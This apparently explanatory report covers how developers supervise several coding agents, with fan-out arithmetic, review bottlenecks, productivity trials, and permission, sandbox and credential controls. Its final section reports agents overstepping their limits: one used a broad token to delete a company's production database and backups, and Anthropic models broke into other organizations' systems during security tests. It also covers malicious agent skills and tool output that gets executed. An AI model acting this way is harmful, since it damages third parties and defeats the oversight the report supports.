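In a test, 12 people, most of whom had flying or military experience, each supervised four simulated drones on missions against air defenses. They took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the person had not noticed the problem. Including these waits lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise (the fan-out) by 36 to 67 percent.

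The 36 percent reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the person objected within 30 seconds. People struggled most with a version that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. They became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak, but it is still a reason to test a dashboard rather than assume the dashboard helps.

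Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. In the example, each agent takes up 5 of every 25 minutes, or 20 percent of a person's time. Three agents would keep the person busy 60 percent of the time, four would exceed the 70 percent limit at 80 percent, and five would leave no free time.

### How software agents differ from robots

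The simple formula also holds only for identical robots whose tasks do not affect each other. Tickets A and B in the previous section break this condition because they changed the same line of code, and software tasks also vary widely in length. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions with Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. The median request took two tool calls, but one in a hundred took 113 or more. Agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request, much less than the 20 minutes in the example. At that average, one person could supervise five agents if each request needed one minute of attention, but only two if it needed three. The records end in June 2026, and one person could supervise more agents if the agents could handle longer tasks.

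For a mixed group, Crandall and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to deal with all the others. Suppose one agent works on a major redesign for 60 minutes and then needs 30 minutes of discussion. Two others do small repairs, which take 10 minutes of work and 2 minutes of attention each. Together the three agents need only two-thirds of the person's time, but during the half-hour discussion both repair agents finish and then wait at least 20 minutes.

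Interaction time also grows with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its goals and problems, working out what to do, and giving the command. Choosing and recalling should take longer with more robots. In one test they varied the robots' speed, since people can leave slower robots alone for longer. The estimated effort per interaction was 39 percent higher when people kept 4.4 robots working than when they kept 1.6 working. If running more agents raises the attention each one needs from five minutes to seven, the fan-out in the example drops from five to just under four.

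Recalling a coding task can take especially long because the person has to remember what the agent was supposed to do, which approach it chose and which earlier decisions now limit the options. Osmani (2026), in *Your parallel Agent limit*, describes moving between four agents and never fully recovering from one switch before the next.

A neglected drone may fly into danger, but a software agent that has asked a question can usually wait for the answer. The delay still slows the work, and it can cost money. Providers store the processed history of a conversation for only a limited time, so after a long pause the model may have to process it again, at about ten times the price of reusing the stored work. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues analyzed, most of this repeated processing happened after the person had taken time to read, think and type.

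### The time it takes to review

Even one agent writes faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study from September, puts adult reading speed at about 5.3 tokens per second. The median output speeds in Zhu and colleagues' data were 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex, six to nine times as fast. Their totals imply that an average request produced about 4,700 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read, more than three times as long as the agent took to complete the request. Some of this output is reasoning that the products hide, and much of the rest matters little once the task is done. People instead supervise agents by reading summaries, test results and the final change to the code.

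Reviewing those changes sets a limit of its own. If each agent delivers a change every 30 minutes and each change takes 10 minutes to review, one agent creates 20 minutes of review an hour. Three agents fill the reviewer's hour:

agents = minutes between one agent's changes ÷ minutes to review a change = 30 ÷ 10 = 3

This leaves no time for questions. If each change also needs five minutes of help along the way, the person can supervise only two agents.

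The person can review six changes an hour however many agents produce them. With a fourth agent, two more changes arrive each hour than the person can review, so after eight hours 16 changes are waiting, which would take two hours and 40 minutes to review. If faster agents each deliver a change every 15 minutes, one agent creates 40 minutes of review an hour and two create 80, which is more than one person can do.

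In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, 79.4 percent of agents' pull requests (changes proposed for review) were open at the same time as another pull request from an agent. An open request may be waiting for tests or for its author, so this figure does not measure the reviewers' backlog.

Developers noticed early that review limited how many agents they could run. *New trend*, by the newsletter writer Gergely, quotes Simon Willison, who could focus on reviewing only one significant change at a time but found more and more small jobs, such as research and maintenance, that he could run alongside it. Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, had cut back on parallel agents because "it's only so much my mind can review!"

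### What it would take to run 50 agents

The team behind the coding product Kiro reports 50 agents per engineer. At the rates above, 50 agents would deliver 100 changes an hour, and reviewing them would take 1,000 minutes. One person could keep up only if something changed drastically:

| What changes | Value in the example | Value needed for 50 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Review time per change | 10 minutes | 36 seconds |
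| Time between one agent's changes | 30 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Share of changes a person reviews | 100% | 6% |

Each row assumes that the other two values stay the same, but it is more plausible that several values differ together. Suppose each agent works for two and a half hours per change, automatic checks settle half of the changes, and the rest take six minutes each to review. Fifty agents then deliver 20 changes an hour, and the person spends the full hour reviewing ten of them. However, longer tasks usually produce larger changes, which may take longer to review.

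The agents would also have to work with very little help. By the fan-out formula, one person can supervise 50 agents only if their neglect time is 49 times as long as their interaction time. An agent that needs five minutes of attention would have to work alone for more than four hours, and one that works alone for 20 minutes could get only about 24 seconds of attention.

Somebody also has to supply the tasks. Even in the slower combination, the agents need 20 new tasks an hour. Olsen and Wood found a version of this problem, which they call task saturation. When all the robots started in one corner of the maze, only a few had anywhere useful to go, so people left the others idle.

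An orchestrator can take over much of the assigning. If a person directs five orchestrators and each runs nine subagents, there are 50 agents, but the person gets questions from only five. The amount of code to review stays the same unless the subagents together produce a smaller result. If 50 agents each deliver a different feature, the reviewer has to understand 50 features. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem because together they needed to produce only one proof, which a computer could check.

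### Interviews and an experiment at Microsoft

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Half were doctoral interns, and the others were engineers, senior researchers and managers. Most worked with two to four sessions, and eight of the 14 usually ran three. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described spreading small, separate issues over 20 cloud sessions. On average, they did 45 percent of their coding with parallel sessions, 49 percent with a single session and 6 percent without AI.

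The 14 participants mostly started another agent because they were waiting for the first one, and the extra agents then filled their free time. One person who ran five or six at once was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" or redirecting it. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions added work. They often returned to a session and found it stuck on a question or an error, the same kind of unnoticed waiting that caused the most trouble for the drone operators. One could not remember an agent's instructions. Seven kept written logs so that they and the agents could pick up a task again. Another participant found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time would have.

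The researchers then built ParallelPilot, a web application that works alongside a developer's usual coding tools. It analyzes a set of tickets for dependencies and shared files, then proposes which agent should do each one, and in what order. While the agents work, it logs each session and shows all of them on a dashboard. A card on the dashboard blinks when an agent has a question, hits an error or has been inactive for a long time.

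Sixteen other Microsoft employees, most of them new to parallel agents, tried ParallelPilot. Each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets with GitHub Copilot alone, and another 20 minutes to work on a different project with Copilot and ParallelPilot. The researchers varied the order and which tools were used for which project.

| Average result | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
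| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Effort of keeping track of agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, but the peak number of agents rose by only 41 percent, so agents probably also spent less time waiting or interfering with each other. The small gains in control and redirection could be due to chance, though with 16 people the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

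The dashboard seems to have reduced the waiting time in the fan-out formula, but it did little to help participants judge what an agent had done or decide how to correct it. Nine of the 16 saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify. Some felt they understood less of the work because they no longer had to reconstruct each agent's progress themselves. One said they were "not thinking as hard" with the dashboard, and another was less likely to inspect an agent's work closely.

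Participants in the experiment did not have to review code, the task that most often limits experienced users. They also did not have to merge changes or handle pull requests, and the researchers checked only that the finished tickets corresponded to changes in the code. The 63 percent gain is therefore in how fast people got tickets implemented, and the gain in reviewed, usable work could be much smaller.

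Twenty minutes is also too short for people to forget what an agent was doing, so the study probably underestimates how hard it is to return to a task. Fourteen participants finished all six tickets with ParallelPilot and had none left to work on, which may have hidden part of its benefit. The study tested planning, logs and dashboard together, so its results can't be used to tell whether the dashboard or the automatic plan contributed more.

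### Reports of a dozen agents

Some developers report much higher numbers. In March 2026, Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, wrote that a person should run at most two agents. By June, Duthu was running a dozen, according to *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*.

Duthu gives two reasons for the change. The agents could now finish most tasks without help, and Claude Code's agent view showed which session was waiting for an answer. Finding old sessions had been as much of a burden as watching the active ones. When a colleague commented on a change days later, Duthu might have to search 40 terminal tabs for the agent that had written it. Naming the sessions and pinning the important ones to the top of the list mostly solved this.

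Some of the dozen sessions are only waiting for a reviewer, though, because Duthu keeps each one open until its change has been approved, merged and put into use. More than two rarely need attention within the same five minutes, but two simultaneous requests are as tiring as they were in March. Over three weeks, Duthu closed about 30 small issues from the backlog this way, or two per working day, in addition to other work.

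Much of the burden moved to colleagues, who had to review more changes. Duthu thinks the team is faster overall but isn't certain that all 30 issues were worth a reviewer's time. Mergify sells tools for merging and reviewing changes, so it has a commercial interest in the problem Duthu describes.

Osmani, who works with three or four agents at once, instead judges output by how much code is fit to merge without another look. Osmani finds that three well-supervised agents produce more such code than six half-supervised ones, even though the six appear to produce more. For a two-hour session, Osmani gives each of three agents a task whose result will take half an hour to review, which adds up to 90 minutes of review. The same review formula gives a limit of four agents, so Osmani stays one below it. Osmani also repeats Willison's remark that running four agents in parallel leaves a person worn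 out by 11 in the morning.

Company-wide figures are harder to compare with these. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. A workday is counted as eight hours, so one agent running day and night would account for three. Use also varies widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at public prices and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI's count of people who run four or more agents at once includes subagents, so a person with one orchestrator and three subagents qualifies.

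| Report | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Osmani | 3 to 4 | Agents under close supervision |
| Long and colleagues, most interviewees | 2 to 4 | Sessions at one time |
| Long and colleagues, one interviewee | 20 | Cloud sessions on small, separate issues |
| Duthu | About 12 | Open sessions, including finished work awaiting approval |
| OpenAI | 3.1 | Agent-workdays per human workday |

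These reports are good evidence that one person can keep a dozen sessions open, at least when the tasks are small and well defined. It is hard to infer from them how many agents a typical developer should run, because people who tried a dozen and gave up are less likely to write about it, and nobody ran the same work with fewer agents for comparison. The numbers also go out of date quickly, as Duthu's did within three months. Longer tasks often still need people. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one intervention.

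Olsen and Wood describe finding a person's limit more directly, by adding robots until the total amount of finished work stops rising. A development team could do the same by running two, four and eight agents on similar tasks for several weeks each. It would have to count only changes that passed review and did not need repair later, and include the time colleagues spent reviewing them. For a single session, Osmani suggests a quicker test, in which people start with one agent fewer than feels right and treat falling confidence in the work they accept as a sign that they have reached their limit.

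## How the work of the supervising person changes

A developer supervising three agents writes little code. They spend their time deciding what is worth building, describing it exactly, dividing it into tasks, answering the agents' questions, judging the results and taking responsibility for them. Developers have always done these things, but they used to do many of them while writing the code.

### One feature, before and after

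Suppose the online shop from the earlier example wants to let customers cancel an order. A developer who builds this by hand first talks to the product manager, who wants customers to be able to cancel until the warehouse has packed the goods. The developer makes a rough plan and starts writing code. Two hours later, the developer notices that the code for looking up an order's parcel returns a list, and realizes that an order can ship in two parcels. The developer calls the warehouse and settles the rule for those orders. By evening the feature works, and the developer knows why every line is there.

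With agents, the developer has to think of the two parcels before any code exists, or hope that an agent asks. The day therefore starts with a written brief. *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026) recommends that a brief state the intended outcome, the relevant part of the code, the constraints, what the agent should leave alone, and which checks the result must pass. For the shop, one constraint is that canceled orders stay in the database, because the accounts need them.

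An agent then drafts a plan. The developer sees that two parts of it depend on a new order status, "canceled", and has one agent add that first. Then a second agent builds the customer's button while a third writes the code that issues the refund and returns the goods to stock. The third agent stops to ask how to handle orders split into two parcels, which the developer forgot to mention, so the developer calls the warehouse. When the work comes back, all the tests pass, but the developer notices that clicking the button twice would trigger two refunds. The agent fixes this, and the developer reads the whole change again in case the fix altered something else.

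With invented but plausible times, the developer's day changes like this:

| Developer's time | Writing the code | Supervising agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding and specifying | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Planning and dividing | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing code | 240 minutes | 0 |
| Answering agents' questions | 0 | 30 minutes |
| Testing and reviewing | 90 minutes | 135 minutes |
| Total | 390 minutes | 300 minutes |

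The agents do four hours of coding that the developer used to do, but the developer saves only an hour and a half because the other tasks grow by two and a half hours. The developer can gain more by working on a second feature while the agents are busy, but then has to switch between the two. The developer is also still accountable for the code, and will have to explain what happened to the shop if a customer later gets two refunds.

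Dividing the work seems to affect whether it succeeds. Robbes and colleagues cite a study by Kumar and others of 19 developers using the coding tool Cursor. Developers who handed over a whole task were less successful than those who split it into parts. The main obstacle was that the agent lacked knowledge specific to the project, often things that nobody had written down, and results improved when developers supplied it. More skilled developers may be more likely to split tasks, so splitting may not explain all of the difference.

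### How 17 developers oversee their agents

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Participants were recruited through professional contacts and those contacts' contacts. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. The interviews covered what participants did before, during and after an agent's work, and the paper sorts their answers into four kinds of oversight.

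| Kind of oversight | What developers did | What made it hard |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must not delete | They knew little about how the agent worked, and some never changed the default settings |
| Planning with the agent | Corrected its plan, split the task, sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves | They could not tell beforehand how much detail the agent needed |
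| Watching it work | Glanced at its log, or noticed that it was taking unusually long | An agent that had gone wrong was hard to redirect |
| Review afterward | Read the changes, ran tests, asked the agent for diagrams | The code was unfamiliar, and every fix called for another review |

Earlier research on oversight focused on watching and reviewing. These developers also did a good deal of work before the agent started. One kept improving a file of basic instructions about the project and called it "the most important asset". Another had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision and then, hours later, make a different one elsewhere in the same code.

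Participants rarely watched their agents work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the participants assigned small tasks that the agents finished quickly. Someone who leaves an agent running for hours may need to look in more often, so the study is a weaker guide to long tasks than to short ones. The participants were also heavy users at well-funded companies, where the cost of running agents hardly mattered, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

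People reviewed code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line that would go into a larger system, because colleagues making decisions in meetings relied on that developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

Most reviews fell somewhere in between, and for these the participants used four shortcuts. They assumed the agent had done what its plan said, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent when they did not know the programming library or language.

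Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because nobody has time to read everything. In the shop example, though, the first two would have let the double refund through, because the plan was sound and no test clicked the button twice. One participant argued that developers could stop reading the code if people guaranteed that the tests captured everything the designer wanted. That would move the work from reading code to writing and checking tests, and somebody would still have to think of testing a second click. Another participant gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. This catches mistakes that only one agent makes, but both agents may overlook the same thing. Interviews can't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

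### Fifty agents at Kiro

The highest number of agents per person in the previous section, 50, came from Kiro, a coding product from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviewed Kathy Kam, who leads Kiro's engineering. Fifty is the most that one engineer on the team might run at a time, not the average. Some agents plan or write code, while others review it, fix it or open pull requests. If each change passes through five agents, 50 agents have ten changes in progress, which is much easier for a person to follow than 50 separate changes.

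Kam describes the engineer's main job as arranging the work so that each agent can run with as little interruption as possible. This lengthens neglect time in the fan-out formula. An agent given information only about its own task tends to produce something "locally optimal" that causes trouble for everyone else, so the engineers spend much of their time planning how to split the work and writing down the team's conventions.

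They also have to decide which choices deserve more thought, and Kam uses an old Amazon distinction for this. A "two-way door" is a decision the team can easily reverse, and a "one-way door" is one that is very hard to undo. Kiro's Crew Apps, which add functions to the product, are loosely connected to the rest of it, so the team wants as many as possible and can tolerate some bad ones. The team gives more scrutiny to how Kiro handles memory, because that becomes hard to change once users rely on it.

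In the online shop, the wording on the cancel button is easy to change back, but canceled orders that have been deleted can't be recovered unless the shop has backups. A developer with an hour for review should therefore spend most of it on the database. Some changes become harder to reverse over time. A small extension is easy to remove on its first day, but much less so after a thousand customers have built their work around it, so the team has to reassess how reversible it is as use grows.

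Doerrfeld warns that people can game counts of lines of code and pull requests, and advises teams to track how often they have to undo a change or instruct an agent again. Those figures would show whether the agents' work is reliable. Kam's number measures only how many agents an engineer can run at once, and it comes from a company that sells the product.

### How far the comparison with managers holds

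Osmani argues that people who run several agents are doing a manager's job, since they get results through work they do not do themselves. They have to write assignments that make sense without further explanation, decide how much freedom to give the agents, and judge the outcome without having seen every step.

Several management habits carry over. Osmani would hand over routine changes completely, set checkpoints for work on parts that other code depends on, and keep decisions about architecture and security. An agent that makes no significant progress in 15 minutes should stop and report what is blocking it. Osmani also decides in advance what would justify abandoning a feature, because when building takes little effort, a team can easily fill its product with features that nobody needs.

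The comparison with employees works less well after the work is assigned. Employees who get a refund wrong have a reputation and a job at stake, and they can usually explain what they were thinking. An agent has no job to lose, and its explanations are less dependable. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed estimated that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10 percent of the time, and that it sounded just as confident when it was wrong.

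A developer whose agents wrote everything has to answer for all of it alone. A manager is also responsible for employees' mistakes, but can leave a senior engineer to answer for part of a system and does not need to know that part in detail.

Unlike an employee, who remembers why the team rejected an idea last month, an agent usually starts a new session with only the information the harness loads. To make up for this, many projects keep a file of instructions, often called AGENTS.md, that agents read before they start, but it contains only what somebody thought to write down.

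A developer can make a correction last by adding it to the same file. Otherwise, it normally affects only the current session, because the model itself stays the same. Every agent that loads the file gets the correction at once, whereas a manager may have to teach ten employees one by one. For a rule that fits in a sentence, such as never deleting an order, agents may well be easier to teach than people.

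Judgment is harder to put in a file. An employee who has dealt with the shop's customers for a year develops a sense of which unusual cases matter, without anyone listing them. Developers also learn what their agent tends to get wrong, as one interview participant described, and use that to decide where to give more guidance. Some of that experience becomes outdated if a new model makes different mistakes, as it may.

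Agents also deliver work faster than one person can review it, whereas employees can review each other's changes before the manager sees them. Osmani recommends limiting the number of active agents and having a second agent review the first one's code. The second review saves the developer reading only if they have good reason to trust the reviewing agent.

Dhanorkar and colleagues call the new role "developer-manager". The closest human equivalent is probably a technical lead who writes every assignment and approves every change. The job is narrower than managing people, which also includes hiring, pay, training and career development, and it involves much closer contact with the code.

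### METR's trials

It is hard for the people doing the work to judge whether the new division of labor saves time. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested for time savings by having experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task and compared the times.

In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. Robbes and colleagues report that the developers used Cursor interactively, accepted only 44 percent of the code it generated and spent 9 percent of their time waiting for it, which helps explain the slowdown. The developers still believed that AI had made them faster. The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who knew their projects very well, and it is not a guide to current agents.

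METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Estimated effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest a gain, but both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR considers the trial unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.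 METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

These omissions probably made the measured gain too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) supports this with a reanalysis of the data, which estimated a speedup of 6 percent over all tasks and 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted a large saving. Developers were therefore right, at least on average, about where AI would help more, and they tended to hold back those tasks.

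Running several agents also makes time per task hard to measure in a trial. A developer might work on two tasks from nine to eleven, switching to one whenever an agent is busy with the other. Each task would take two hours by the clock, but the developer would spend only two hours on both combined. Recording two hours for each would hide all the time saved by working in parallel. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

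### Faster work and more valuable work

METR has since tried other methods. In one, METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own technical staff to estimate that their Claude Code tasks in January 2026 would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without the agent. Running more agents at once may have contributed to the higher values. The researcher behind the estimate treats it as a soft upper limit and believes the true gain in productivity was much lower.

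Saving a lot of time on a task can bring only a small gain, because people choose different tasks when they have agents. Suppose a researcher spends an hour having an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken ten hours by hand. The researcher would never have spent ten hours on it, so the gain is the dashboard's value minus the value of the hour spent, and could be negative.

To separate gains in speed from gains in value, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked in three different ways about the value of their work, respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times what they would have produced without AI.

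These answers are probably too high as well. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that finding, reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR also examined seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

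Respondents also estimated that in March 2025, midway through the trial that measured a slowdown, AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable. They and the trial's participants were different people with different jobs, so both results could be right. But a company that wants to know what its agents contribute should not rely on asking the people who use them. METR suggests also asking managers, who may have a better view of what a team delivers.

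### Effort, understanding and skill

Typing less does not necessarily make the day easier. Duthu found it tiring to answer several agents at once. Two participants in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues described the effort of understanding code that agents had written. One wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and needed quite a while to find out how the code worked. The other compared agents' code to someone else's handwriting, which takes longer to read than one's own.

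Agents also let people work beyond what they know. One participant had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". The feature worked, and without an agent it might have needed another developer. But someone new to a language is less likely to notice code that looks normal and is wrong, so the review gave less protection than an equally long review in a familiar language.

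METR's trial provides some evidence of how attached developers have become to their agents. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Another compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. In the survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, though the choice was hypothetical.

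People can dislike working without AI and still be able to do it, so to detect a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same developers without AI at intervals. Such a loss would matter for supervision because, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out, a developer needs technical intuition for the final check even when agents write all the code. Developers used to acquire that intuition largely by writing code themselves.

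### From written code to delivered software

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers still had to approve it. In a survey by the software company Sonar, cited in the same article, 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025. Such shares are a poor measure of productivity, since a team could let agents write all its code and deliver no more than before.

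Counting finished changes gives a closer measure of useful work. An analysis by Sarkar, cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues, found that organizations that used Cursor's agent merged 26 percent more changes than those that did not. A merged change has passed review, but it may still fail in use. Dubach reports in a blog post on AI and productivity that DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, links AI use to higher throughput and to more changes that fail or need repair.

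Greater instability can cancel out higher throughput. Suppose a team delivers 100 changes a month and 10 fail, leaving 90 good ones. With agents it delivers 120, but 30 fail, so it still has 90 good changes and now has three times as many failures to repair. If the failure rate had stayed at 10 percent, the team would have had 108 good changes. A company therefore has to count failures and repairs as well as output to tell whether agents have helped.

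In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). But a few weeks later, the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, in an interview covered in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding is firmer evidence than an executive's judgment because it rests on an index of model capabilities, which had risen at a steady rate. However, it cannot rule out a speedup that began later.

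Google DeepMind also reported that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer the work or contribute to it. AI could still have written most of the code, because an agent can write every line of a change that a person specified and corrected. The figure doesn't measure how much time people spent, since it includes both changes that engineers largely wrote themselves and changes that needed only a single remark.

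## What agents may do without asking

A developer who steers several agents cannot watch every step, so somebody has to decide in advance which steps the agents may take alone. People who write an agent's tool catalog decide much of this, because the agent can act only through the tools they list. An agent with tools only for invoices and small refunds, for example, cannot delete a database.

A shell has no list of permitted actions, so an agent using one can do anything that the computer, the network and the available credentials allow. Mak and colleagues warn that a shell needs separate controls on what it can execute and reach. To keep the agent away from a database, for example, the company has to think of the database beforehand and block every route to it.

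The text of a command also doesn't reliably show what the command will do. `python report.py` may add up a column or send the customer list to a stranger, depending on the contents of a file that the agent may have written a minute earlier. Users who tire of approving such commands often approve all of them at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule in June 2026 that allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent had rules such as "allow everything that starts with python", which are nearly as permissive. Programs restricted to a catalog are easier to contain, but Felendler and colleagues found that they too create openings for attack, because text returned by a tool can end up in code that the agent runs.

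### Limits on files, network, credentials, spending and time

Coding agents usually have two separate controls. An approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask, and a sandbox determines what its programs can reach. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* both describe this split. The sandbox still limits a command that a person approved by mistake.

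**Files.** On a developer's computer, Codex can typically write only to the folder it is working in. Reading needs a limit too, because an agent that can read a password file and reach the internet can send the passwords out without changing anything on disk. A later review of the code would show nothing unusual.

**Network.** Network access is off by default in Codex. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows a list of expected addresses, blocks some others, such as a public text-sharing site, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Administrators set these rules, and users cannot override them. An agent can still send data out through an allowed address, because a site it downloads code from may also accept uploads.

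**Credentials.** In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single request to the cloud provider, Railway, also deleted the backups stored with the database, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had found a token, which works like a password, on a developer's machine. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the token was long-lived and valid for the whole account.

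Railway gave people who deleted a database from its dashboard 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested by programs took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company has since given those requests the same 48 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that PocketOS got its data back and that Railway began reassessing its tokens so that customers could limit them more finely. A token that could only read logs, or one that had expired with the task it was made for, would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent tried.

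**Spending and time.** An agent can also do damage by repeating an action that would be harmless once. If twenty agents got stuck retrying at $3 an hour each, they would spend $3,600 over a 60-hour weekend. The harness or the provider should enforce a spending limit, because an agent may miscount its own spending. The limit should cover an orchestrator and its subagents together. Otherwise the orchestrator could overspend by starting more agents, even if each one stayed within its own budget. A time limit on the task can also limit how long agents can use their credentials, if the credentials expire when the time runs out.

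A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions may not hold. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had behaved badly, because they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the models had actually been cut off from the internet.

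Operators can test isolation much more easily than a model's judgment. Before the agent starts, they can run a program inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside address, and cancel the task if the program connects. This check doesn't help when the task needs internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

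### Integrations and skills that other people will use

When an agent builds its own integration, the easiest credential to give it is the developer's login. For an accounting service, that login might let the agent change bank details when it only needs to read invoices. A better credential belongs to this integration alone, allows only reading invoices, and expires after a day. If it leaks, the company can cancel it without interrupting other work. People may be slow to cancel a leaked credential that ten programs share, because canceling it stops all ten.

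Some services offer only credentials that permit everything. The harness can then hold the credential itself, as in Cloudflare's Code Mode, and forward only approved requests.

If an agent writes an integration and uses it for one task in its own sandbox, a mistake affects only that task. If the agent saves the integration for the whole company, the code will run with other people's files and credentials, and most of those people will never read it. Someone other than the agent should therefore review the code first. The reviewer needs to check where it sends data, what permissions it requires, whether it contains a password, and what happens if it runs twice. Any later change needs a new review.

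Skills from strangers carry the same risk, and may also be deliberately harmful. Installing a skill typically gives its scripts all the user's rights. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and flagged 4,287 that contained suspicious patterns. They ran these in isolated containers with fake credentials, reviewed the ones that behaved suspiciously, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was described as a calculator, but its code gave an outsider control of the user's computer. A single actor was behind 54 percent of the malicious skills, and the registries removed all 157.

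That is about one skill in 630, which is probably too low, since the researchers assumed that skills matching no pattern were harmless. It also doesn't measure the risk to an average user, who may install only popular skills. The 703 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), drawn from a different source, public repositories on the skill-sharing site ClawHub, also came mostly from a few large campaigns. A company that relied on pattern searches alone would face many false alarms, because in the study of the two registries they flagged 27 skills for every one that proved malicious. Running a new skill in a sandbox with fake credentials takes more work but left far fewer suspect skills.

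### Approval by a person

With action approval, a person allows or refuses a step before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most edits, shell commands and network requests. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself mean that users are careless.

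Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of such commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused about 5 percent. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may refuse more often.

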